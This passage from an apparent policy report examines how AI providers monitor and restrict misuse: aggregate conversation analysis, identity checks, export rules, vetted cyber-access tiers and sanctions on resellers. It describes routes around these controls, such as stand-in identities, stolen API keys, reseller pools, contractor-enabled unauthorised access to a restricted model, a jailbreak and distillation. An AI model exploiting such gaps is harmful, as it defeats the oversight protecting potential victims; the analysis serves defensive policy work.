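One reply is that a provider can learn a lot without reading individual conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that uses Anthropic's AI models to analyse millions of conversations and shows staff only the overall patterns. The company ran it on one million conversations and has used it to find coordinated attempts at abuse. Staff might see that many accounts were producing the same unusual kind of report, and then decide whether to look closer.

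But summaries can reveal private details too. *CanaryBench* (2026) shows how a summary of a group of conversations could include someone's email address. It recommends never copying users' words into published summaries, and setting a minimum group size, which was 25 in its experiments.

A minimum group size also protects spies. A propaganda office with dozens of accounts would probably show up as a pattern, but a single criminal working for one officer would probably be too unusual to form a group of 25, so someone would have to open his account to find him. A reasonable compromise would be to use aggregate analysis to find campaigns, and let staff read an individual's conversations only when there is already evidence of harm, such as a classifier's flag or a victim's complaint. This would miss a criminal who served a state without producing such evidence.

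## Identity checks and the hidden customer: banking, cloud computing and AI

A provider can look for a hidden customer without reading anyone's conversations, by asking people who they are when they open an account. Banks have long had to run these know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and AI companies have begun to run simpler versions.

The simplest KYC check shows that an identity document is genuine and that the person presenting it matches the photograph. If the customer is a company, the checker also confirms that the company exists and that the applicant has authority to act for it. In a stricter check, the checker also identifies the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and asks what the customer wants the account for.

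An AI account can benefit someone who is not a beneficial owner of the business that holds it. Mali's intelligence service got a surveillance platform from a consultant in Bamako, and nothing suggests that the service owned any part of the consultant's business. If Anthropic had asked who owned the business, a truthful answer would not have mentioned the service.

### Banks and the people behind companies

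The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standard against money laundering. It expects banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, take reasonable steps to confirm who they are, and monitor the account afterwards. Each country decides how large a share makes someone a beneficial owner, up to a maximum of 25%. If nobody holds that much, the bank has to look for someone who controls the company in another way. If it finds nobody, it records a senior manager.

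A company with five shareholders who own 20% each therefore has no beneficial owner by shareholding alone, and the bank has to work out whether one of them gives the others orders. If a sole shareholder holds the shares for somebody else, the paperwork can be complete and still name the wrong person.

The US Treasury uses a different threshold for sanctions. Americans may not do business with a company if sanctioned people together own 50% or more of it, directly or through other companies, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. Suppose a sanctioned man owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. His share of the software firm is only 36%, but the rule still covers the firm because each stake in the chain is at least 50%. The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so it would no longer apply automatically if he sold his shares to a friend and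 kept running the firm.

Banks also have customers with customers of their own. A small bank in Estonia may send dollars through an account with a large bank in New York, called its correspondent. The New York bank sees the Estonian bank's name on the account, much as an AI company sees a reseller's. FATF expects the New York bank to examine the Estonian bank's business, reputation and controls, but clarified in 2016 that the New York bank does not have to check each of the Estonian bank's customers. It can ask about a payment that looks odd.

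This works only if the foreign bank tells the truth. Between 2007 and 2015, roughly €200 billion passed through the accounts of foreign customers at the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, and much of it was suspicious. In 2022 Danske pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to defraud American banks, which it had misled about those customers and its own controls. The American banks had asked questions for years, and prosecutors were eventually able to build a case on Danske's answers.

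Findley, Nielson and Sharman also tested the checks directly for *Global Shell Games* (2014), posing as consultants who wanted to set up anonymous companies. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms that form companies for clients, in 182 countries. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% that asked for none at all. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. The experiment measured only what firms asked for in their replies, and some might have asked for more before taking any money.

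LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance software and so has an interest in the subject, estimated that complying with financial-crime rules cost $206 billion worldwide in 2023. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal money, and probably about 0.2%. Seizures understate what the rules achieve, because the rules will also have kept some criminals away from banks or made them pay launderers more. But nobody has shown that these effects are large enough to justify the expense.

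Identity checks also harm some people who have done nothing wrong. Between 2011 and 2018 the number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth, partly because large banks found it cheaper to drop customers in risky countries than to check them. An AI company that had to answer for its resellers' customers would have the same incentive to drop customers rather than check them.

Good public registers make the checks easier. Britain's company register began compulsory identity checks on directors and major owners in November 2025. In March 2025, by contrast, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a law that had required them to report their owners to the government. An AI provider that wants to know who owns a Delaware company may have to rely on what the company tells it.

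### Renting computers

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed KYC checks for cloud companies. A 2021 presidential order had called for them because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets. Under the proposal, cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer company or had substantial control over it. They would also have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran the same checks, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models with abilities useful for hacking. The department could have exempted companies with good enough anti-abuse programmes.

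The proposal had apparently not taken effect by June 2026, when FDD Action (2026), a campaign group, was arguing that the United States should require cloud companies to run KYC checks. The group was concerned about Chinese companies that train AI models on American chips they rent abroad.

This is also the main argument for extending the checks to AI computing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes checking only customers who use very large amounts of computing power, since few need that much and cloud companies can measure it. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China but do not clearly cover the same chips when a Chinese company rents them.

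The gap goes back to 2009. That year the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that renting out computing power was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In January 2025 BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* warned cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if a customer whose ultimate parent company was headquartered in certain foreign countries wanted help to train very capable models. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

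Congress has tried to close the gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. The bill would let BIS control foreigners' remote access to anything its export rules already cover. Baker McKenzie notes in *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that this could include online software as well as rented servers. IAPS thinks the Senate version, which Senator Dave McCormick's office announced in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), defines cloud services too narrowly.

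In November 2026 BIS issued a rule without waiting for the bill. The rule applies mainly to the supply of chips, not to renting computing power. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally abolishes most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

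Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule as requiring data centres to "perform robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect ownership. This is close to what banks do. But the requirement starts at a total processing performance (the measure that export rules use for chips) of 12 million, which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips at about 15,800 each. A company training a large model could easily exceed that, but a ransomware affiliate or intelligence officer who rents a few chips to run an open-weight model would fall far below it.

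Ownership rules are also easy for governments to trade away. In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on listed foreign companies to firms at least half owned by those companies, but it suspended the extension that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. The chip rules have been steadier. In June 2026 BIS confirmed that its licence requirements apply to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) advised exporters to identify their customers' ultimate owners.

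### Buying a finished model

None of these rules covers a person who simply subscribes to Claude or ChatGPT. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but not to establish who is behind each customer. AI companies have mostly written their own rules, which differ a good deal.

In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies controlled by owners in countries where it does not sell, wherever the companies operate. One test of control in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) is direct or indirect ownership of more than 50%. Anthropic's reason is that such companies may have to cooperate with intelligence services even if their staff would prefer not to. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) said the rule could affect hundreds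 of millions in revenue and called it the first of its kind from a major American AI company.

Other companies look at where the customer is registered. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google confirmed selling advanced AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales are legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to China's military.

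Anthropic's ownership rule should have shut Alibaba out completely, but Alibaba got in through false accounts. It might have used them even without the rule, since Anthropic would not knowingly have let a competitor copy its model. Still, OpenAI and Google have a registered customer whose use they can monitor, while Anthropic had to find out who its customer was. An ownership rule keeps out companies that obey it but does not help the provider identify those that lie.

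Anthropic began asking some users for identification in April 2026. Qian describes Claude as the first major consumer AI platform to ask for both a government document and a live selfie. The company asks only in certain cases, such as when its systems detect something unusual about an account. Qian says she could still use Claude from mainland China without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation has to give its legal name, address and registration number, and the person applying for it has to show identification. The page doesn't mention any questions about the organisation's owners or clients. Anthropic could use the registration number to look up the owners in countries with a public register.

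OpenAI introduced its identity check in April 2025 for organisations that wanted its most advanced models through the API. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that each identity document could at first verify one organisation every 90 days. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. OpenAI may also compare a business's details with official registration or tax records and ask what it does or how it intends to use the service. A customer who fails can keep any access they already had, so the check protects only the features that require it.

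An AI company may know little about its users. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States, from two of its strongest models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary published by Foreign Policy In Focus. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards.

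### Five users, one check

A provider that combined the strictest parts of all these checks would require every applicant to show a passport, take a live selfie, register any company, name everyone who owned at least 25% of it, and say what the account was for. It would also compare the names with sanctions and wanted lists. Even with all these checks, five kinds of user could be working for an intelligence service.

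| User | What the provider records | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal under his own name | His real name and face | His crimes, unless he is on a list, and any official he deals with |
| A paid stand-in | A real person who agreed to the check | Who uses the account afterwards |
| A contractor with an undisclosed client | A genuine business and its true owner | The client |
| A thief with a customer's key | The victim's details, all correct | That anyone else is using the key |
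| A reseller | The reseller and perhaps its owners | Every one of its customers |

**A criminal who signs up under his own name** is the easiest to stop if he is already notorious. Alexsey Belan was already wanted when the FSB recruited him, so a check against wanted lists should have found him. Karim Baratov had no such record and would have passed, even if the provider had asked about his clients. But the provider would have had his name and face when the police asked for them.

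**The paid stand-in** is a real person who passes the identity check and lets someone else use the account. Qian describes agents who recruit such people in poorer countries, and cites an earlier trade in iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya, which sold for under $30 each. If verified identities cost the same, enough for the 5,380 false accounts that Moonshot used over ten days would cost about $160,000, which a large AI company could afford. The limit of one account per person still matters over time, because each ban uses up someone's identity and the recruiter has to find another person. It matters much less to an intelligence officer, who may need only one account.

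**A contractor with an undisclosed client** may apply without saying anything false. An ownership rule would exclude i-Soon because it was a Shanghai company, regardless of its ministry clients, so the same company in a permitted country would pass. A provider could ask contractors to name their clients, as banks ask about the source of a large deposit. But lawyers, consultants and security testers often owe their clients confidentiality, and a dishonest contractor would name somebody harmless. The question would mainly help later, because a contractor who had hidden a client would have made a false statement.

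A thief who uses a customer's stolen key never goes through an identity check. In the case Anthropic reported, suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole a key whose owner could have passed any such check. Checks may make theft more attractive, because a verified company's key can give access to models that a new account can't use. The defences that work against stolen keys are spending limits, alerts about unusual use and quick cancellation.

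A provider that sells through a reseller is in the same position as the New York bank. A contract can require the reseller to check its customers and answer questions about suspicious ones, but a dishonest reseller can invent the answers. MiniMax hid its reseller behind a shell company, so a provider would have had to find out who owned the shell before it could apply an ownership rule. Even then, it would have learned about MiniMax but nothing about the reseller's customers.

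The check therefore works best against the criminal with a record and worst against the thief. In the other three cases, it gives investigators a real person or company to start from, though one or more steps away from the beneficiary.

### Costs for honest users

Honest people have to pass the check too, and some will fail it. They may have no passport, live in a country whose documents the provider doesn't accept, or have a registered address that doesn't match. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a business owner complained that the verification company had accepted the owner's documents in August 2025 but OpenAI still refused access without a useful explanation. A single complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and the companies don't publish their error rates.

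Even a low rate of wrongful refusals would affect many people. The invented provider described earlier has 10 million accounts, of which criminals hold 2,000, including 40 held by state helpers. If the check wrongly refused 1% of honest users and stopped half of the criminals, it would shut out about 100,000 honest people and 1,000 criminals. Twenty of those criminals would be state helpers, so the check would refuse about 5,000 honest users for every state helper it stopped.

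Checking only accounts that the monitor had already flagged would be much fairer. In that example the monitor flagged about 1,000 innocent users, so a 1% error rate in the identity check would wrongly exclude about ten. But the check would then come after the suspicious activity, and the provider could ban many of the criminals on the evidence of their prompts alone. An identity check is more useful for ambiguous work, such as searching for software flaws, where a genuine security company can easily show that it exists.

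A store of identity documents is itself worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said that hackers who broke into a contractor's system might have seen the identity photos of about 70,000 users. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a developer's sarcastic forum post, raises the same risk for AI, describing biometric data being auctioned after a verification company goes bankrupt or gets hacked. A list of passports linked to AI accounts would show an intelligence service which foreign engineers and officials use which models.

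Anthropic has reduced this risk by leaving the documents with Persona, the company that runs its checks. Anthropic's staff can view them there, for instance to review an appeal, but Anthropic says it does not copy the images into its own systems. A thief would need to break into both companies to match faces with conversations. A provider could also have the documents deleted after a successful check, keeping only a name and a date. That would protect users better, but investigators would lose a photograph that might show who had really taken the check.

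People who fail the check, or don't want to take it, can go elsewhere. The complaining business owner was already looking at OpenAI's competitors, and a criminal could do the same or run an open-weight model. Moving him to a weaker model is still a gain if it helps him less, but the provider can no longer monitor him, and a company with good monitoring might prefer to keep him. The best argument for a common legal requirement is that if only one company checks identities, it mostly sends its worst customers to the others.

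The harm to stand-ins is harder to justify. Qian warns that someone can open a fraudulent bank account with a face collected for an AI account, and that the face's owner may be blamed. Stricter checks increase the demand for stand-ins.

### Costs for criminals and spies

Supporters of identity checks can answer that even imperfect checks make abuse more expensive. Whether they make it expensive enough depends on who is paying. In the earlier invented comparison, an intelligence service paid 2 units to rent a criminal's account and servers, and saved 13 compared with using AI under its own cover. The rent would have to rise to 15 units before the saving disappeared. A student who uses a transfer station because it costs a tenth of the official price would give up long before that. Checks would therefore deter many ordinary buyers before they deterred a spy. That could make the spy easier to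 find, because investigators would have fewer innocent accounts to sort through, but most of the people deterred would never have been a threat.

A more reliable benefit is that checks create links for an investigator to follow. An account opened under an invented name gives the investigator little to pursue once the provider closes it. A stand-in can describe the recruiter, and a company has a director whose name may appear behind a dozen accounts. Verified identities could also supply the first accounts that Khilar's method needed to find the rest of a campaign. This would help a provider break up a reseller's pool even if it never learned that an intelligence officer was among the customers.

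The third benefit of identity checks is that they can make prosecution easier. Using somebody else's passport is a crime in most countries, and a written lie about a company's owner or purpose can be evidence of fraud. Prosecutors would not have to prove that the account served a foreign state, which is the hardest part of any case about a cyber proxy. Danske's false answers to American banks led to a guilty plea even though most of its customers were beyond prosecutors' reach. An AI company would need to ask customers clear questions and keep their answers to make similar prosecutions possible.

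Whether someone who lies in an identity check can be prosecuted depends on where they live. A confirmed address in Moscow would let American prosecutors name the person in an indictment but probably do little else, while Baratov, who lived in Canada, went to prison. A criminal protected by his own government has an obvious reason to use a stand-in in another country, so the person police could most easily arrest might be someone who was paid $30 for a photograph and knew nothing about the account.

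## Restricted access to the strongest models and action against intermediaries

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began choosing which customers could use their models' full hacking abilities. If this system of trusted access works, a criminal with an ordinary account can offer an intelligence service only the abilities available to ordinary users.

### Who gets the strongest models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to about a dozen large organisations and more than 40 others that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix such flaws. CyberScoop reports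 that Anthropic later added about 150 organisations in 15 countries, by which time the model had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

Ordinary customers got access to Fable 5 in June. Techdirt describes it as a Mythos-class model with extra guardrails. Anthropic set these guardrails cautiously, and Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that the company expected them to block some legitimate security work too.

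Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | User limit | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | No default limit | Two days |
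| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals go through Anthropic's usual identity check and describe their security work. A security-testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs outside evidence of its work, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and proof of a recent job. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

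OpenAI started a similar scheme in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes its expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for a published flaw and offered to help check for vulnerable systems instead, but it wrote the exploit for a vetted defender. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group, would run the exploit against a live target. OpenAI meant that model to be more permissive about such work than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

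By the end of November, OpenAI was calling the scheme Daybreak and had divided it into two tiers, Blue for defensive work and Red for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Blue users, and GPT-6 Cyber requires separate approval in addition to Red access. Approved customers may not resell access or pass it on to their own clients.

These schemes go beyond an identity check by requiring applicants to show what work they do. That makes a new front company less useful, but an established contractor with a secret government client may have all the right certificates. Anthropic requires separate approval for client work, and the contractor must explain what its clients receive. Under the usual arrangement, clients may receive only finished work that the contractor's staff have reviewed. A dishonest contractor could leave the secret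 client out of its application, and that client would need only the finished work.

Anthropic's rules deal better with stolen keys. Approved organisations must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for roughly three weeks. Under the seven-day rule, they would have lost access within a week unless they had also stolen the replacement key.

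A trusted employee is harder to guard against. Peter Williams sold his employer's exploits to a Russian broker. He managed a unit that made exploits for the US government, so he would probably have passed any background check. Someone in his position with Red Team Access could ask a model to find flaws as part of his job and then sell a few of them. The 75-user limit reduces the number of people who could do this, but the provider would see a tester doing authorised work in its logs.

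### The Discord group

Outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a handful of people in a private Discord group got in, partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor. According to The Next Web, the group gathers information about unreleased AI models and had been using Mythos regularly. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence of access beyond one contractor's systems.

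Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the announcement, so the group could have used the model for that long. Nobody has linked the group to a state, but its members did not have to pass Anthropic's vetting because they knew someone who already had access through a contractor. Intelligence services have long recruited people with that kind of access. By contrast, the hacker who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model without such a contact failed every time.

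### What the lack of cases shows

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that, apart from one case of illicit distillation, none of its misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Fable or Mythos-class models. It attributes this partly to safeguards that greatly reduce what the models will do in harmful hacking.

The safeguards may well have worked, but criminals had little time to test them. Fable went on general sale only in June, and Anthropic shut it down on 12 June because of the US export order. According to Techdirt, a jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards) prompted the order after Amazon told the government about it. Uren notes that Anthropic announced the end of the controls on 30 June. Fable was therefore on general sale for only about two of the nine months that Anthropic's report covers.

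An absence of published misuse cases is weaker evidence that a new model's safeguards work if the model is little used. Suppose a company publishes 30 misuse cases in nine months, and criminals use its models in the same proportions as everyone else. If a new model is available for two of those months and handles 5% of use, the expected number of cases involving it would be about a third, and the chance of seeing none would be 72%, even if its safeguards did nothing. If it handled 30% of use, the expected number would be two, and the chance of seeing none would fall to 14%. Anthropic doesn't publish the number of cases it investigates or how its traffic divides between models, so outsiders can't tell which example is closer.

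For Mythos, the small number of users is an even more likely explanation, since a few hundred vetted organisations would probably include few criminals whatever the safeguards.

Anthropic could also have missed some misuse, because someone who gets past a safeguard without triggering an alert leaves no case to report. A lack of reported misuse also doesn't show that there was no unauthorised use. The Discord group used Mythos without permission during the period the report covers but doesn't appear among the published cases. However, the group may have done nothing malicious, and Anthropic published only selected cases.

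The better evidence of deterrence concerns Zhipu, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Before releasing GLM 5.3, its researchers turned public data about software flaws into hacking exercises and tried to train on a stronger model's solutions. They started with Fable but eventually gave up on it because its safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic then saw Zhipu employees switch to its older model Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model, expressly because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. They used Opus mainly to grade the other model's answers.

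Anthropic knows that its safeguards deterred Zhipu from using Fable, but Zhipu got its hacking solutions from another company's model instead. The safeguards set Zhipu back only by how much more it could have learned from Fable than from the other model. If it would have learned about the same from both, Anthropic protected its own model but hardly slowed Zhipu down.

A criminal working for an intelligence service might do the same, trying the strongest model first and moving to one with weaker safeguards if it refused. Anthropic would see his activity fall, while the other company might see only a new customer. But Zhipu is a single case, and a company with many engineers can switch models more easily than one hacker.

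Trusted access also burdens honest users. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, which is probably easier for well-connected companies than for a small hospital's IT department. Conner (2026) also notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the Trump administration had not published its framework for strong AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies were allowed to share them with foreign governments.

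### Open-weight models and the length of the delay

Restricting access to a model only delays a determined user until an open-weight model can do the same work. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Users can then remove its safeguards.

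The best open-weight models, which are Chinese, trail the strongest closed ones by some months in general ability. The gap in hacking is less certain, because hacking also depends on the tools around a model, and a company that trains on hacking solutions, as Zhipu did, could close the gap faster than others.

Anyone with powerful enough computers could have Mythos Preview's abilities in January 2027 if open-weight models take nine months to match it, or in October 2027 if they take 18 months. Distillation may shorten the wait. According to Uren, Anthropic told US lawmakers that Alibaba's distillation campaign would help Chinese companies match Mythos Preview's hacking ability sooner. CNAS agrees that distillation helps but accepts that outsiders can't measure by how much, because they would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data.

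A delay of nine months could still be valuable. If a software maker fixes a flaw in July and its customers install the update, a spy who finds the same flaw in January can't use it against them. The delay would matter most for the thousands of flaws that Glasswing members found. But many organisations are slow to install updates, and the delay protects them less.

The delay also matters much more for some jobs than for others. Sorting stolen emails or writing a convincing message in another language does not need the best model, so restrictions on Mythos hardly affect a service that wants those things. The delay matters more for finding new flaws in well-tested software, because defenders with stronger models may already have found whatever a weaker model can find. A state would probably pay a criminal most for access to a restricted model when it wants to find such flaws.

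A state with strong models of its own has less to gain from a criminal's access to frontier models. CNAS reports that China's security agencies have adopted DeepSeek's models, and that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a Chinese firm on a system that runs on a DeepSeek model. In the earlier invented comparison, a frontier model cut a job's cost from 100 units to 20, so a criminal's account would save 80 units for a service without any model. If the service's own model had already cut the cost to 30, the account would save only ten more units, and the criminal could read the prompts written by the service's staff.

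China may therefore use resellers less for espionage than the number of Chinese resellers suggests, although its AI companies have good reason to keep buying from them. Russia, Iran and smaller states may gain more from a criminal's account, but they can also download Chinese open-weight models. A criminal can therefore sell them only the advantage that the best restricted model has over the best free one, and that advantage ends if free models catch up.

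### Legal action against sellers

CNAS thinks some resellers are already breaking American law. Using false credentials to reach a model may be wire fraud or unauthorised access to a computer, and handling the payments may be money laundering. Prosecutors still have to catch the sellers. In December 2024 Microsoft brought a civil case against the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Customers used the service to make sexual deepfakes. The named defendants were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and Britain.

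Governments can impose sanctions without arresting anyone. Baker McKenzie reports that the February 2026 sanctions on the network behind Operation Zero, the broker that bought Williams's exploits, were the first under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. They are a useful precedent for acting against a middleman whose final customer is unknown. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes later sanctions on the business network of an engineer who is appealing his conviction for stealing Google's AI secrets.

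Both cases concerned stolen trade secrets, while an AI reseller mostly sells answers that any approved customer could get, so governments would probably need other laws to act against most resellers. Feldman argues that Washington already has the tools. CNAS sees a gap in one of them, the Entity List, which is the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. The department doesn't currently treat online access to a model as covered by the list, so listing a reseller would warn American companies about it but might not stop them from serving it.

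CNAS proposes that the president declare a national emergency and use economic-emergency powers to close this gap. The government could then forbid American companies to provide AI services to named foreigners. It would first impose full financial sanctions on resellers that took part in documented campaigns and ban AI services to the Chinese developers behind those campaigns. Developers that continued would also face full sanctions. Because resellers reopen under new names, CNAS also wants AI companies to look more closely at new resellers that share servers, staff or payment channels with a sanctioned one.

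These proposals target distillation, but they would also affect a spy who used the same reseller. They would do little about a criminal who obtained his own account, or about stolen files that an intelligence service buys.

Political will may be a bigger obstacle than the law. According to Uren, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had planned to add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List, but the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Moonshot's release of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July revived the argument. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) writes that the release brought a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle. That month US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions over the "theft" of American models were possible, according to International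 Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026).

### Why sellers come back

Police have more experience acting against criminal hackers than against AI resellers, and the hackers have often returned. Hakmeh and colleagues write that operations such as Cronos, the takedown of the LockBit ransomware group, brought short-term gains. They also cite some evidence that ransomware fell significantly after police targeted the servers and financial networks that the groups relied on. But members moved to successor groups or to other crimes, such as identity theft, and LockBit is now on version 5.0 of its ransomware.

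The researchers attribute this mainly to suppliers that often survive when police break up a group, such as hosting companies, payment processors and cryptocurrency exchanges. The group's successor can hire them again. Governments also act separately, under different laws, and criminals exploit the gaps. The researchers recommend combining prosecutions with sanctions that several governments impose on the suppliers at the same time.

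One operation in mid-2026 came close to this approach. Agencies from seven jurisdictions, including Europol, and six security firms took down the infostealer StealC and Amadey, the criminal malware whose bots Russian spies had used against Ukrainian soldiers. They took 326 servers and 142 domains. This cut off the spies' access to Amadey's bots, at least for a while, and the police did not have to know how the spies had gained it.

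AI resellers depend on suppliers too, such as the people who open accounts for them. But CNAS notes that nobody can remove the free software for pooling accounts, because deleting one copy does not stop someone from setting up another. Resellers also plan for losses. CloseAI, a large Chinese service, lists the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary operating expenses.

Uren expects resellers to survive anything short of a total ban because there is too much money in the trade. He adds that the June export controls probably would have stopped Chinese distillation only because they blocked everyone's access to the models. He also bet that resellers were already working on access to Fable. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), he had already doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese AI companies.

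He is probably right that the trade will continue, but making it less reliable could still help. Suppose a provider takes 20 days to find and ban a reseller's pool of accounts, and the reseller takes one day to replace it. Customers then have access about 95% of the time. If the provider takes five days and the reseller also takes five, customers have access half the time. If the provider takes five days but the reseller still takes only one, customers have access about 83% of the time. Action against the suppliers matters because it slows replacement.

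Unlike a student, an officer using the model during a break-in may not be able to wait five days. He could keep accounts with several resellers, but then more strangers could read his prompts.

Anthropic says it tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against all of them together, instead of only banning accounts one by one. This makes each ban more damaging, but the organisation may keep its access while investigators are connecting the accounts.

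### Sharing information

When Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable, Anthropic could see which developer they were moving to, but only that developer could see what they did there. Anthropic does share some of its findings. For example, it gave details of the fake dating apps to the AI developers whose models the operators had also used.

American law makes companies cautious about sharing information. Competitors may worry about antitrust law, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may reveal about their customers. A 2015 law protects companies that share evidence of hacking, but CNAS says it doesn't clearly cover signs of distillation, because distillation abuses a paid service without breaking into anything. By the same reasoning, the law should apply more clearly when a criminal uses a model to attack a company.

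CNAS wants the government to confirm that companies may share account details, network addresses and behaviour patterns, but not what customers wrote. It also proposes a shared database of hashes, which are short codes calculated from prompts. Two companies that received the same prompt would get the same code, so they could spot a campaign without seeing what each other's customers wrote. The database would be well suited to detecting distillation, in which thousands of accounts send similar requests. It would rarely catch a spy whose questions are unique, so payment and network details would be more useful for that.

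The Frontier Model Forum already helps its members share information and could run such a system, but CNAS notes that xAI, a large American developer, does not belong to it. Companies that route customers' requests to several providers would also need to take part, since they often know more about the customer than the model's developer does.

Governments know things that AI companies can't learn from their logs. In the hypothetical case described earlier, a ransomware affiliate's request about a manufacturer looked ordinary to anyone who didn't know that the manufacturer made parts for military drones. An intelligence agency might know that, and might also know that a foreign service had been trying to hack the manufacturer for months. CNAS recommends that the US National Security Agency share such information with AI companies, and that the government give security clearances to a few of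 their staff when it can't make the information public.

Like other outside tips, these would be a useful check on state flags, but they would also give one government influence over whose conversations a company reads. A cleared employee could not describe the evidence to a wrongly suspected customer or ask outsiders to check it. The agency would have little reason to warn Anthropic or OpenAI about a criminal working for the United States or one of its allies.
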